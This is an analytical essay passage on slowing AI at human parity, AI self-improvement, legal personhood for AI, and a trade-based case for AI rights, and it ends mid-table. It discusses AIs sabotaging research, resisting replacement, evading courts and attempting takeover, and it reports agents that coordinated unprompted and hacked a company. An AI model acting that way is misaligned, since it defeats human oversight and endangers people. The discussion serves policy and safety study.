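Amodei wants to slow AI down, but he also gives one of the strongest reasons not to. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, each year of delay would mean that a great many people die whom AI could have saved. The number of deaths would depend on the level at which AI stopped. Millions of human-level AI researchers might find many of the same cures, so stopping at human level would probably lead to fewer of these deaths than stopping now.

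Developers who stop may also lose the lead. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. If only the leading companies stopped, others might pass them within months. Amodei rejects a complete halt because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build more powerful AI first. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's attempt to set a good example while leading the race also encourages its rivals to race.

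People could abuse the power to slow other developers down. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow AI research at every company except one it favoured. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to get rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, while the argument about AI is public and most people are wary of the industry. But Amodei hasn't said how capable a company's AI must be before his rules apply, so smaller developers can't tell whether the rules would cover them.

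Both sides of the debate over slowing AI development have money at stake. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down. UA.News reports that the journalist Reed Albergotti thinks a slowdown would help AI companies financially, because each better model costs so much more than the last.

### Whether an AI would have reason to improve itself

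Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* give the standard argument that AI would try to improve itself even if nobody told it to. Becoming more capable would help an AI achieve almost any goal. An AI that makes paper clips could make more of them if it knew more about metals, and one that looks for cancer drugs could find more if it understood cells better. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* gives the same reason for thinking that AIs will probably improve themselves once they can.

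The argument works best for an AI that pursues a goal over a long time. An AI that only has to answer one question within a few hours gains nothing from a month of self-improvement.

Omohundro and Bostrom also expected an AI to protect its goals from change, since it would be less likely to achieve a goal that it had stopped pursuing. Salib argues that this gives an AI a reason not to improve itself. An AI that builds a more capable successor faces the same danger that people face when they build AI, because the successor might pursue something else and be powerful enough to get its way. (Salib says that words such as "fear" and "want" can be read as metaphors here. He needs only an AI that acts as if it had goals.)

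His example starts with an AI whose training rewards it for making paper clips. It learns to pursue bending metal into clips, which earned the reward during training but isn't quite the same as making paper clips. It then trains a successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting clips in moulds is quicker, and learns to pursue casting. The successor would then take metal away from bending, and the first AI couldn't stop it.

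Salib describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open locked chests in a virtual world that always had more chests than keys. When they gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were useless. It had learned to pursue keys as well as chests. An AI could train a successor with the same reward it was trained on, but its actual goals would be spread across billions of parameters that nobody yet knows how to read.

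Salib predicts that AI progress would pause at roughly human level. To improve itself safely, an AI must recognise the danger, know how to build better AI, and be able to make the result share its goals. The last requires solving the alignment problem, which people also face. Most people can understand the danger, few can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. If AI acquires these abilities in the same order, it will recognise the danger before it can remove it. The pause would last until people or AIs solved alignment, so it might be short.

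His conclusion also depends on how much of its goal the AI could achieve without improving. Suppose it could achieve 10 percent, while a successor would achieve 90 percent if it shared the goal and nothing if it didn't. Building the successor is the better choice if the chance of a shared goal is above one in nine. If the AI could achieve 60 percent on its own, the chance would have to be above two in three. A human-level AI under close human control might achieve very little, so it could have good reason to take the risk.

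### When the AI changes itself, or people give the order

An AI might try to avoid the problem by improving itself instead of building a replacement. Salib thinks this makes little difference if the improvement involves more training, because training can change goals as well as abilities. An AI whose goals had changed would have no reason to change them back. In a shorter version of his argument, he doubts that an AI could notice such a shift in time to stop it, unless it could understand its own parameters.

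But many improvements don't change the parameters. An AI could use better tools, run on more chips or spend longer on each problem, and its goals would probably stay the same. Salib accepts that faster hardware is a fairly safe way for an AI to improve, but he expects people to notice, since the AI might have to build a chip factory. It could instead rent chips, or write software that runs the same model faster on the ones it has. Such changes might take a human-level AI well past any individual person, at least in how much it could get done.

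Salib also doubts that making copies would be safe for the AI. Training usually rewards an AI for what it does itself, so each copy might pursue its own results and compete with the others. An incident in July 2026 is some evidence against this. Chan and colleagues describe how OpenAI assigned about 1,200 agents to work separately on security tests, but agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. They worked together without anyone telling them to, though they had similar tasks and may have had little to compete for.

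So far, people decide when to train a new model, and AI helps because they tell it to. Salib's argument doesn't cover AI that people use as a tool and that doesn't understand its own goals. He also warns that people could push AI past human level themselves. If current models have any reason to avoid building successors, it hasn't kept them from writing most of Anthropic's new code. A company whose model refused could retrain it or use a different one, so progress would stop only if nearly every capable AI refused.

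Salib thinks AIs might be able to coordinate to stop AI progress, because they may be able to read each other's code and there may be only a few of them at first. They could also sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs. They would have an extra motive, since companies tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. But if a company could build a successor without its current AI's help, that AI might do better by cooperating, which would give it a chance to pass on its goals. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could let a single unaligned AI deliberately corrupt every later one. An AI with that opportunity would have a reason to keep progress going.

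## The grounds for giving an AI legal status at human parity

Legal scholars have asked for more than thirty years whether an AI could be a legal person. Many of their arguments assume an AI about as capable as a human, and that assumption would soon be out of date if AI passed that level quickly. But some reasons for giving AI legal status have little to do with how capable it is, and those could still apply.

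### A bundle of rights and duties

According to Artificial Lawyer's *Should AI Be Granted ‘Legal Personality’?* (2025), the Law Commission of England and Wales describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and duties that can include owning property, making contracts and going to court. Different kinds of legal person can have different bundles, so a legislature could let an AI own property without letting it vote.

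Corporations are the most familiar example of partial legal personality. A corporation can own property, borrow money, make contracts and commit crimes. But even in the United States, which arguably protects corporations the most, they have no right against self-incrimination, as the law professor Simon Chesterman notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (2020). Legal personality also doesn't require intelligence. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and human guardians act on its behalf.

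Some rivers are legal persons, but American courts have refused that status to chimpanzees despite their intelligence. In 2013 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, sought writs of habeas corpus, which people use to challenge unlawful detention, for four captive chimpanzees. A New York appeals court didn't dispute that the animals were intelligent, autonomous and self-aware, but it refused because they couldn't bear legal duties in return for rights.

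Chesterman finds this reasoning curious, since infants and people in comas can't bear duties either and are still legal persons. Another court answered that such people are members of the human community, which he calls circular. That answer suggests species mattered more than ability. Colorado's Supreme Court also rejected a petition on behalf of five elephants in January 2025 and noted that every such petition from the group had failed, according to Duane Morris' *Colorado Supreme Court Concludes (Unsurprisingly) That Elephants Aren’t Persons*. A Hawaii appeals court reached the same result a year later, as inversecondemnation (2026) reports.

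### Why a new legal person might be useful

The grounds for legal personality can be instrumental, concerning its usefulness to society, or inherent, concerning what the entity itself is owed. Corporations have legal personality mainly on instrumental grounds, because it makes trade and investment easier.

The most common instrumental argument for giving AI legal personality is that it would fill liability gaps. If an AI causes harm that its maker couldn't predict and its user couldn't prevent, the victim may have nobody to sue. According to the law firm Wiggin, the Law Commission mentions this advantage and also says that legal personality might encourage innovation.

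Suing an AI doesn't help a victim if the AI has no assets. Suppose a driverless car causes $5 million of damage, and the law has made the car a legal person with $1 million of its own. The victims could collect only that $1 million unless a court let them sue the manufacturer as well. If the manufacturer would otherwise have had to pay for everything, the car's legal personality has made the victims worse off. Chesterman thinks that producers and users would probably benefit from such an arrangement, and that people often exaggerate the gaps in existing law. Compulsory insurance could pay the victims without making the car a person.

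Legislators can also close a gap in liability directly. California's Assembly Bill 316, signed in October 2025, stops developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Random Lengths News' *Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Children Online From AI* (2025).

The case for letting AI make contracts is even weaker, because software already makes them on behalf of people and companies. In high-frequency trading, for example, one firm's algorithm makes deals with another's. An AI would need property to pay damages or keep its side of a contract, but that only matters once it is a legal person, so it isn't a reason to grant that status.

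A separate argument is that AI should own what it creates. In 2019 Stephen Thaler tested this by applying for patents in Britain, Europe and the United States that named an AI system called DABUS as the inventor. All three patent offices refused. The British office accepted that DABUS had made the inventions, but the law required a human inventor, so it would have refused a more capable AI as well. Societies can also reward creative work by an AI without rewarding the AI itself. In 2019 a Chinese court ordered a company to pay Tencent for copying a financial report that Tencent's software had written.

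The instrumental arguments require an AI to act with some independence, but not to be at human level. A trading program with no other abilities could raise all the same questions about liability and contracts.

### What an AI might be owed

The inherent grounds for giving an AI legal status are consciousness, interests and autonomy. A conscious AI would have experiences, and if some were unpleasant, it would have an interest in avoiding them. An autonomous AI would choose its own goals and act on them. These traits don't have to occur together, since a being might suffer without being able to plan, or a machine might pursue goals without feeling anything.

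Nobody knows how to test an AI for consciousness. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), an opinion piece in The Regulatory Review, cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade. According to the article, no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. The survey measures the expectations of AI researchers, who may know little about consciousness.

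If consciousness is what matters, AI could deserve some legal protection long before it reached human level. Torturing a chimpanzee is a crime even though chimpanzees are not legal persons. An AI could also pass human level in every field without being conscious. Visa Kurki, a legal philosopher whom Chesterman quotes, ends a discussion of AI personality by saying that many of its questions would need reconsidering if some AIs became sentient, but he doesn't say the same about AIs becoming more intelligent.

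Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, sets a higher bar for full legal personality on inherent grounds. An AI would have to show that it experiences the world, feels obligation and can explain why it acts. Some people, such as newborn babies, lack the last two abilities, so the requirement seems open to his own objection to the chimpanzee rulings.

Some people would grant legal personality even earlier, on the basis of what an entity may become. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that Idaho and Utah deny personality to AI but have laws recognising embryos as people. It asks why potential is enough for an embryo but not for an AI that may come to share human characteristics. One answer is that an embryo itself develops into a person, whereas an AI company usually trains a new system, so the potential belongs to the lineage of systems rather than to any existing one.

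### The parity argument

According to the parity argument, an AI indistinguishable from a human should have a comparable legal status because the law should treat like cases alike. The main dispute is about which similarities matter.

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the law professor Lawrence Solum presented two thought experiments. In the first, somebody wants to appoint an AI as a trustee, and the question is mostly whether it could do the job. In the second, an AI claims individual rights under the US Constitution, which raises the question of what an AI could claim for itself. Both cases were hypothetical because he thought that no program of the time had abilities that would justify a serious judicial inquiry.

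Solum related these cases to a philosophical dispute about thinking machines. In Turing's imitation game of 1950, now known as the Turing test, a questioner exchanges written messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing proposed asking whether a machine could fool people in this game instead of the harder question of whether it could think. The philosopher John Searle replied by imagining a man in a room who answers messages in Chinese by following a rule book. People outside think he understands Chinese, but he doesn't know a word of it. Searle concluded that a program could pass for an intelligent being without understanding anything.

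Solum asked what practical difference it would make if an AI lacked real understanding. If an AI trustee invested the money well and dealt sensibly with the beneficiaries, an opponent would have to explain why its lack of understanding mattered. This approach is useful for deciding whether an AI can do a job, because the beneficiaries care mainly about how well the trustee does it. It is less useful for deciding whether an AI should have a right to be free from suffering, since an AI that only appeared to suffer would not be harmed if people ignored its apparent suffering.

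Chesterman thinks the parity argument underlies much of the later writing on AI personality, including work presented as being about practical benefits. He rejects the argument, partly because of what Neil Richards and William Smart call the "android fallacy", treating machines as if they were human. Experiments show that people are more likely to credit a machine with moral sense if it looks human, speaks naturally or merely has a name. In his 2026 chapter he adds that the Turing test measures whether a machine can deceive people in conversation, and that sounding human no more justifies legal personality for an AI than for a parrot.

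Chesterman is right that human-like conversation is weak evidence of consciousness, because language models learn from human writing and would probably talk about feelings whether or not they had any. Defenders of the parity argument can answer that behaviour is also the main evidence people have about one another's minds. But people have similar brains and a common evolutionary history, so it is reasonable to assume that they have similar experiences. Chesterman accepts that artificial beings with moral worth comparable to that of humans may one day exist, and concludes only that AI shouldn't have legal personality for the foreseeable future.

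Chesterman also questions the assumption that an AI equal to humans would remain human-like, writing that once AI reaches equality, "there is no reason to assume that AI advances would stop there". His remark is brief and doesn't explain how AI would get further, but the advantages of copying, faster hardware and further research support the claim. Deliberate restraint could still stop AI at human level, although no developer has committed to that. For Chesterman, the prospect of superintelligence raises the further instrumental question of whether legal status could influence the behaviour of AI that has surpassed people.

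Whether an AI would lose its claim to legal status by surpassing people depends on why parity mattered. Some people treat human-like behaviour as evidence of consciousness, and a conscious AI would still be conscious after it became more capable. Others treat human ability as a minimum qualification, which a more capable AI would still meet. But if the claim is that AI should have the same status as people because the two are alike, that claim weakens as they become less alike.

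The Turing test can't establish that an AI is at human level. One of the first programs to win a prize based on the test did so partly by making spelling mistakes, which the judges took for human error. An AI far more capable than people could also pass by hiding what it can do.

### Which grounds depend on ability

The New York chimpanzee ruling made rights depend on reciprocal duties. By that standard, an AI would qualify for legal status only if it could have duties. A related ground is that an AI should have legal status only if courts and regulators can govern it. Fines and lawsuits influence a corporation because its human managers care about them, but a fine would affect an AI's behaviour only if the AI was built to care about money.

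| Ground | Does it depend on ability? | Could greater ability weaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| Filling liability gaps | Somewhat: the AI must act independently enough that no person is clearly responsible | Only if courts could no longer make the AI pay |
| Making contracts and holding property | Very little: people can manage these for a legal person, as they do for a corporation | Not by itself |
| Consciousness | Not directly | No, as long as the AI is still conscious |
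| Interests | Not directly | No, although the interests themselves might change |
| Autonomy | Yes: the AI must be able to choose and pursue its own goals | No, unless it loses that independence |
| Competence equal to a human's | Yes | Yes if "equal" means similar, no if it means "at least as good" |
| Reciprocal duties | Yes: the AI must be able to understand and carry out duties | Possibly, if nobody could hold it to them |
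| Being governable | Yes: the AI must respond to courts and regulators | Yes, if it could evade or resist them |

As an AI improved, it could understand its duties better but become harder to hold to them. A court that cared only about understanding would then have more reason to recognise the AI, while one that cared about enforcement would have less.

Even a legal status based on consciousness might not pass from one AI to its successor. A conscious system would keep its claim to that status if better tools made it more capable. But its successor might work quite differently, so people would need separate evidence that it was conscious too.

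### The law as it stands

In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they caused. The following year, hundreds of AI experts argued in an open letter that legal personality for AI would be ethically and legally inappropriate. By April 2020 the Parliament had issued a draft report on AI and intellectual property that opposed giving AI personality of any kind. In 2026 Chesterman still discussed electronic persons as only a suggestion. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had granted citizenship to a robot called Sophia, but Chesterman dismisses this as a publicity stunt.

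Several American states have instead ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to FastDemocracy. The original bill would also have excluded AI from the definition of "life", but the state senate replaced it with the shorter text, as LegiList's *SB 837* records. Its sponsors cited companies that appointed AI chief executives and attempts to put chatbots on election ballots, according to the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

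Utah's law is especially broad. It defines personhood as having any legal rights or duties, and forbids courts from recognising it in AI, animals, land or bodies of water, according to the Nonhuman Rights Project (2024). The group sued in January 2025, claiming that the legislature had taken over a decision that belongs to the courts. The Regulatory Review reported in June 2026 that the case was still pending. If the group wins, Utah's courts could consider AI personhood but wouldn't have to grant it.

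Other states have considered similar bills. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it apparently went no further. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer and that companies shouldn't be able to blame it for accidents, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026). A Missouri bill would declare AI non-sentient for all purposes under state law, which would bind courts without settling whether AI has experiences.

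Ohio's House Bill 469, also still pending in June, would stop AI from owning property, managing bank accounts or serving as a company executive. Its sponsor wants AI's legal status to be beyond question "no matter how sophisticated" it becomes, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI to include software that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions", so human-like ability would help to bring a system under the ban instead of exempting it.

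An article in The Regulatory Review says that none of these state laws and bills expires automatically or distinguishes current AI from later systems. It recommends a ten-year limit, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the scientific understanding of AI's cognitive states has changed. New evidence about consciousness could trigger such a review, but an increase in AI's capabilities alone might not.

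No legal system appears to make legal personality depend on human-level ability. The Law Commission came closest in 2025, when it said in a discussion paper that it was not clear that any AI was yet "sufficiently advanced" to warrant personality, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*. The discussion paper has no legal force, and "sufficiently advanced" need not mean equal to a human.

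Some legislators have responded to AI that closely resembles people by requiring companies to make the difference clear. A 2025 California law requires the developer of a companion chatbot to disclose that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled, according to *California's Latest AI Law* from BGR. New York went further in October 2026 by prohibiting companion chatbots from suggesting to children that they are real people with emotions, as Boston 25 News reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The New York law would give no rights to an AI that children couldn't tell from a person, and the developer could be sued if the AI claimed to be a person.

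## What happens to that status if the AI passes human ability

Suppose a country grants legal personality to an AI that does most intellectual work about as well as a competent professional. The AI may own property, make contracts and vote. In return, it must pay for any damage it causes, and a court can punish it with a fine or a temporary shutdown. A few years later, the law is unchanged, but the AI runs ten times faster, exists in a thousand copies and has a successor far more capable than any person.

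Part of this example already has political support. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed "non-human corporations" in June 2026, according to *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's case against legal personality for AI.

### How speed and copying change each right

A professional works about 2,000 hours a year, or 80,000 hours in a forty-year career. An AI that runs day and night at ten times human speed does the equivalent of 87,600 hours a year, so it finishes a career's work in eleven months, and a thousand copies finish a thousand careers' work in the same time. They wouldn't earn a thousand careers' pay, because so much extra labour would push pay down and the AI would have to rent chips. But the right to own property has no upper limit, and the legislators who granted it had in mind an owner that saved at a human pace.

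The right to make contracts changes less. A faster AI can sign more contracts, and courts can enforce each one. A far more capable successor is a bigger problem, because it could draft terms whose consequences no human lawyer would foresee. The law already protects consumers from some unfair terms and might have to protect experienced business people in the same way.

An AI casts one ballot however fast it thinks, but copying it would add votes. In a town with 1,500 human voters, a thousand copies would hold 40 percent of the votes, and another thousand would give them a majority. As Brakel points out, "one person, one vote" assumes that nobody can mass-produce persons, and the copies would have nearly the same interests. A persuasive successor might not need extra votes, because it could win over human voters.

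The duty to pay damages becomes easier to escape. Suppose an AI has 1,000 copies, and one that has $10,000 causes $5 million of damage. If every copy is a separate legal person, the victims get only $10,000, even if the other 999 copies are rich. The AI could therefore give all its risky work to its poorest copy. Brakel expects companies to use AI persons similarly, letting them take the risks and then fail. Courts can sometimes make a company's owners pay if they used it to commit fraud, and legislators could write a similar rule for copies.

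If the AI were switched off for a year, it would lose ten years of work at human speed. That is a harsh punishment if there is only one copy, but if there are a thousand, switching one off reduces the group's labour by a tenth of a percent. Brakel doubts that anyone knows whether fines or the threat of being switched off would deter an AI. Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein are more hopeful. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they argue that an AI with long-term goals would have a reason to obey the law once it had money and contracts to lose.

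A fine still deters the AI only if it expects to be caught. If breaking a rule is worth $1 million and the chance of detection is one in two, any fine above $2 million should be enough. If the successor can reduce that chance to one in a hundred, the fine has to exceed $100 million, which may be more than the successor owns.

### Whether copies and successors inherit the status

A new copy of an AI has the same weights and memories as the original. A thousand copies would all remember earning the original's savings, but they can't each own the full amount. Salib and Goldstein suggest that copies with identical goals who can coordinate are best described as a single decision-maker. The law could also treat them as one, like a company with a thousand offices. They would share one vote and one pool of assets, and victims could claim against that pool whichever copy harmed them.

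This works well for the instrumental grounds for legal personality, but less well for the inherent ones. If the AI is conscious, a thousand copies are presumably a thousand conscious beings, and treating 999 of them well doesn't make up for tormenting the other. Copies also diverge as they do different work, and after a few years two of them might want to sue each other. The law would then need a test for when a copy had become a separate person. If each copy that passed the test got its own vote, the AI would have a reason to make its copies differ.

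A successor is a different system, and what it inherits depends on whether the law treats it more like a child or a merged company. A child is a legal person in its own right but doesn't inherit a parent's licence to practise medicine, while a company that merges with another takes over its contracts and debts. The child is the better model for rights based on consciousness, because the successor might not be conscious. Debts are better handled as they are in a merger, because otherwise an AI that owed $5 million could avoid paying by giving everything it had to its successor and shutting itself down.

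Retraining an AI also raises the question of whether it is still the same system. When measuring progress, it is simplest to count each retrained version as a new system, but a law that did so would take away an AI's property whenever somebody retrained it.

### When courts can no longer compel obedience

All these remedies work only if courts can enforce them. In his 2026 chapter, Chesterman argues that licences, liability and sanctions depend on the state's power to compel obedience, and that the state might not have that power over a superintelligence. A superintelligence could predict and block attempts to restrain it, or manipulate people into doing what it wanted. An off switch would be reassuring only as long as the machine made mistakes.

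Chesterman sets out four ways in which states could respond:

1. **Human exclusivity.** The law reserves legal personality for human beings and their institutions.
2. **Prohibition.** Building self-aware or self-replicating machines becomes a crime.
3. **Agency without personality.** AI may act for people in limited fields, such as trading or logistics, but never in its own name, and people remain liable.
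4. **Adaptive governance.** An international charter coordinates standards as they change, so that no country disrupts the others by granting or refusing recognition alone.

Human exclusivity and agency without personality would both have prevented the trouble in the example, because the AI would have had no vote or property. But if it turned out to be conscious, it would have had no legal claim of its own. Prohibition would make the thousand copies illegal, but Chesterman doubts that bans alone stop a technology from spreading, and he sees no easy way to define the forbidden machines in technical terms. Adaptive governance is the only one of the four designed to change over time, but it depends on international cooperation, which he says has so far been halting at best.

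None of the four options would restore a court's power over an AI that had already escaped it. A law against AI legal personality would be no easier to enforce against such an AI than a fine. The choice among the four therefore matters most while AI is near or below human level.

It therefore matters whether a country could take back a status it granted too early. Chesterman remarks that the circle of legal personality widens slowly but "rarely shrinks". If this holds for AI, a vote granted to an AI at human level will probably still exist when a thousand copies of that AI can use it, which is a good reason to be careful about granting it.

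But the history behind the remark is mostly about slaves, women and others whom the law had wrongly excluded. Nobody later found a good reason to exclude them again, so it is not surprising that the circle didn't shrink. Individuals still lost rights, though. Brakel mentions that single white women had a limited legal personality, much of which passed to their husbands when they married. Rights granted for practical reasons are also easier to withdraw, as when a company is dissolved.

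Salib and Goldstein think people would withdraw AI's rights if they had to. They expect that if an AI tried to overthrow humanity and failed, people would quickly agree that sharing the world with AI was no longer safe. They add that overriding AI's rights for safety would be less morally serious than overriding human rights, because safety was the reason for granting AI those rights. Withdrawal is plausible after an attempted takeover, but less so if the AI just becomes richer and more useful every year, because there may be no frightening event to respond to and many people's incomes may depend on it by then.

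### Why trade might keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein want to give AI legal rights mainly to protect people. They consider an AI with goals different from ours and "moderate power", which covers a wide range of ability around human level. Under current law, its owner can switch it off or retrain it, which would stop it from achieving its goals. It therefore has a reason to disempower people first, and people have a reason to act before it does.

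They describe this as a two-player game between humans and AI. Each can attack the other or leave it alone. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each.

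Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be deleted would be too fragile to solve the problem. People would still make the AI work for them, though on better terms. They would have to leave it more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and still keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. This is possible if the two sides have 5,000 to divide, but not if conflict is slightly more destructive and they have only 3,999. The AI would also suspect that people would take the right back, because every improvement in its treatment leaves them with less.

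Trade is different because both sides gain from it. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. It would need contract rights so that the other party couldn't withhold the computing power, property rights so that its owner couldn't take what it earned, and the right to sue anyone who damaged it. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gotten from a successful surprise attack.

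That calculation treats a gain in the distant future as equal to one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would generally just mean more exchanges were needed, but this is true only if the discount is small. If each exchange is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, an endless series of them adds up to 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, and trade never catches up with attack. For trade to catch up, the discount has to be below 0.06 percent per exchange, a condition frequent trade would easily meet. At a discount of 5 percent a year, the series is worth more than 200,000 with ten exchanges a day, but only about 740 with one a month.

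Even when trade is worth more than attack, peace isn't guaranteed, because a side that expects the other to attack still does better by attacking. This is a stag hunt, a game in which both peace and war are stable. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, cooperating is the better choice only when the other side is more than 1/2 likely to cooperate. If trade is worth 10,000, the threshold falls to 1/6. This is why Salib and Goldstein would rather grant rights too early than too late. By trading fairly with an AI that is still too weak to threaten them, people can show that they intend to cooperate.

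They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have had less religious conflict, and in a randomised experiment, Israelis given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But all these people had roughly equal abilities, so the evidence is much more relevant to AI at human level than to an AI that could do without its trading partners.

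### Whether peace survives a wide gap in ability

Salib and Goldstein consider the losses from war separately from the benefits of trade. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each would expect to end up with 40 percent of the original total on average, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each more than that.

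The same arithmetic gives a less comforting result if the AI is much stronger. If it had a 95 percent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 percent of resources, it could expect to get about 94 percent of them by fighting. Peace would still be better for both sides, but only if people accepted less than 6 percent, so the AI would have no reason to agree to equal terms.

The benefits of trade depend on comparative advantage, which means giving up less to do a job than the other party would. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300 to do it.

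An AI could have a similar reason to hire people. It may be short of chips, though not of time, because it can copy itself. Suppose a human technician takes four hours to repair a rack of servers and charges $80. The AI could control a robot that did the job faster, but this would use chips it could put to more valuable work. The table leaves out the cost of the robot.

| AI | Chip-hours needed for the repair | Value of a chip-hour in its main work | Cost of doing the repair itself |
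|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | 2 | $50 | $100 |
| Ten times better at its main work only | 2 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Ten times better at both | 0.2 | $500 | $100 |
| Ten times better at its main work, a hundred times better at repairs | 0.02 | $500 | $10 |

The human-level AI saves $20 by hiring the technician. If it improves only at its main work, it saves $920, and the technician could charge far more. If it improves equally at its main work and at repairs, it still saves $20. Greater ability therefore doesn't by itself make human labour worthless. But if the AI improves faster at repairs than at its main work, it will eventually pay the technician no more than $10 for the repair, or $2.50 an hour.

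At $2.50 an hour the technician may be unable to afford food and housing. Comparative advantage ensures that both sides can gain at some wage, but that wage may be too low to live on. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade could fail in this way, particularly if the AI is short of something people need to survive. People need energy to survive, but not advanced chips. An AI short of energy might do better to take over the world's power supply and let people starve.

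Salib and Goldstein suggest several ways human labour could keep its value, though they don't claim it certainly will. A more capable AI might build fusion reactors, after which chips would again be the scarce resource. People might keep some skills that robots lack, such as very delicate work with the hands. The law could also forbid AI to improve at the jobs people do best.

Under comparative advantage, an AI gains more from trading with people than from ignoring them, but a powerful AI could also take what they have. If human labour is worth $1 billion a year to the AI and the land and energy that people use are worth $2 billion, trade alone doesn't protect them. The AI must also expect to lose heavily in a conflict. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest ways to keep those losses high, such as an imperfect off-switch, or a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI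 took over.

They concede that peace would fail against an AI so powerful that it would lose almost nothing by fighting and gain almost nothing by trading. They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful before both were true. But granting rights could help an AI become that powerful. If a moderately powerful AI used its income to become much stronger, granting it rights would have delayed a war that people might have won until they could no longer win it.

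To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AI would not be allowed to improve itself without human oversight, copy itself freely or invest in weapons and political influence, and it would have to report how it used its computing power. They also see no strong case for letting it vote, since foreign companies can trade securely without voting. These limits would have prevented most of the changes in the example. But they only restrict what the AI does, so a company could still train a much more capable successor.

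The case for trade is therefore strongest if AI stays at human level or passes it slowly enough for regulators to enforce these duties. If the singularity hypothesis is right, the rights might keep the peace only for a very short time.

### Whether a more capable AI could be owed more

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom describe two ways people might owe some AIs more than they owe each other. A digital mind might gain much more wellbeing than a human from the same resources, or it might have a higher moral status, so that its interests count for more than equally strong human ones.

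The AI in the example could have the first kind of claim. If it is conscious, and running ten times faster gives it ten times as much experience, a thousand copies have 10,000 hours of experience for every hour of one person's. If the aim were to create as much wellbeing as possible, the copies might get nearly all the resources. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a compromise could satisfy both sides. If digital minds made the world vastly richer, people might live very well on one ten-thousandth of the resources, and giving up that share would make little difference to the digital minds.

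Copying also brings reproductive freedom into conflict with equal voting rights, as Bostrom and Shulman recognise. A society can let people have as many children as they like and still give every adult a vote, because children take years to raise. If an AI can copy itself overnight, the society has to limit either the copying or the votes.

Philosophers had already debated whether enhanced humans could have higher moral status. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), Jeff McMahan raised the possibility that if our mental capacities place us above other animals, beings with much greater capacities might stand above us. Allen Buchanan doubted this in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), because he thinks moral status may work like a threshold, so that every being with the capacities of a person has the same status, however great its capacities are. We already treat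 people this way, since a brilliant person has no stronger right to life than an ordinary one.

Thomas Douglas argued in *Human Enhancement and Supra-Personal Moral Status* (2013) that Buchanan's reply fails. Douglas accepts that the existence of higher beings might make it permissible to harm ordinary people in more situations than it is now. But he thinks this need not make things worse overall, because the higher beings would have stronger protection from harm.

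Buchanan and Douglas disagree about whether capacities continue to matter once a being is a person. If Buchanan is right, no AI could deserve a higher status than humans have, however far it passed human ability. On Douglas's view, a status designed to make AI equal to humans could eventually be too low. Humans have equal status despite differing in ability, which seems to support Buchanan, but they differ from each other much less than a superintelligence might differ from them. Greater ability at research or business also need not be the kind of capacity that raises moral status.

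### Five ways to design the status

Legislators who expect AI to match human ability could define its legal status in several ways. The table compares five of them, depending on what happens after AI reaches that level.

| Design | AI stays at parity | AI passes parity slowly | AI passes parity fast | Cost to an AI with moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
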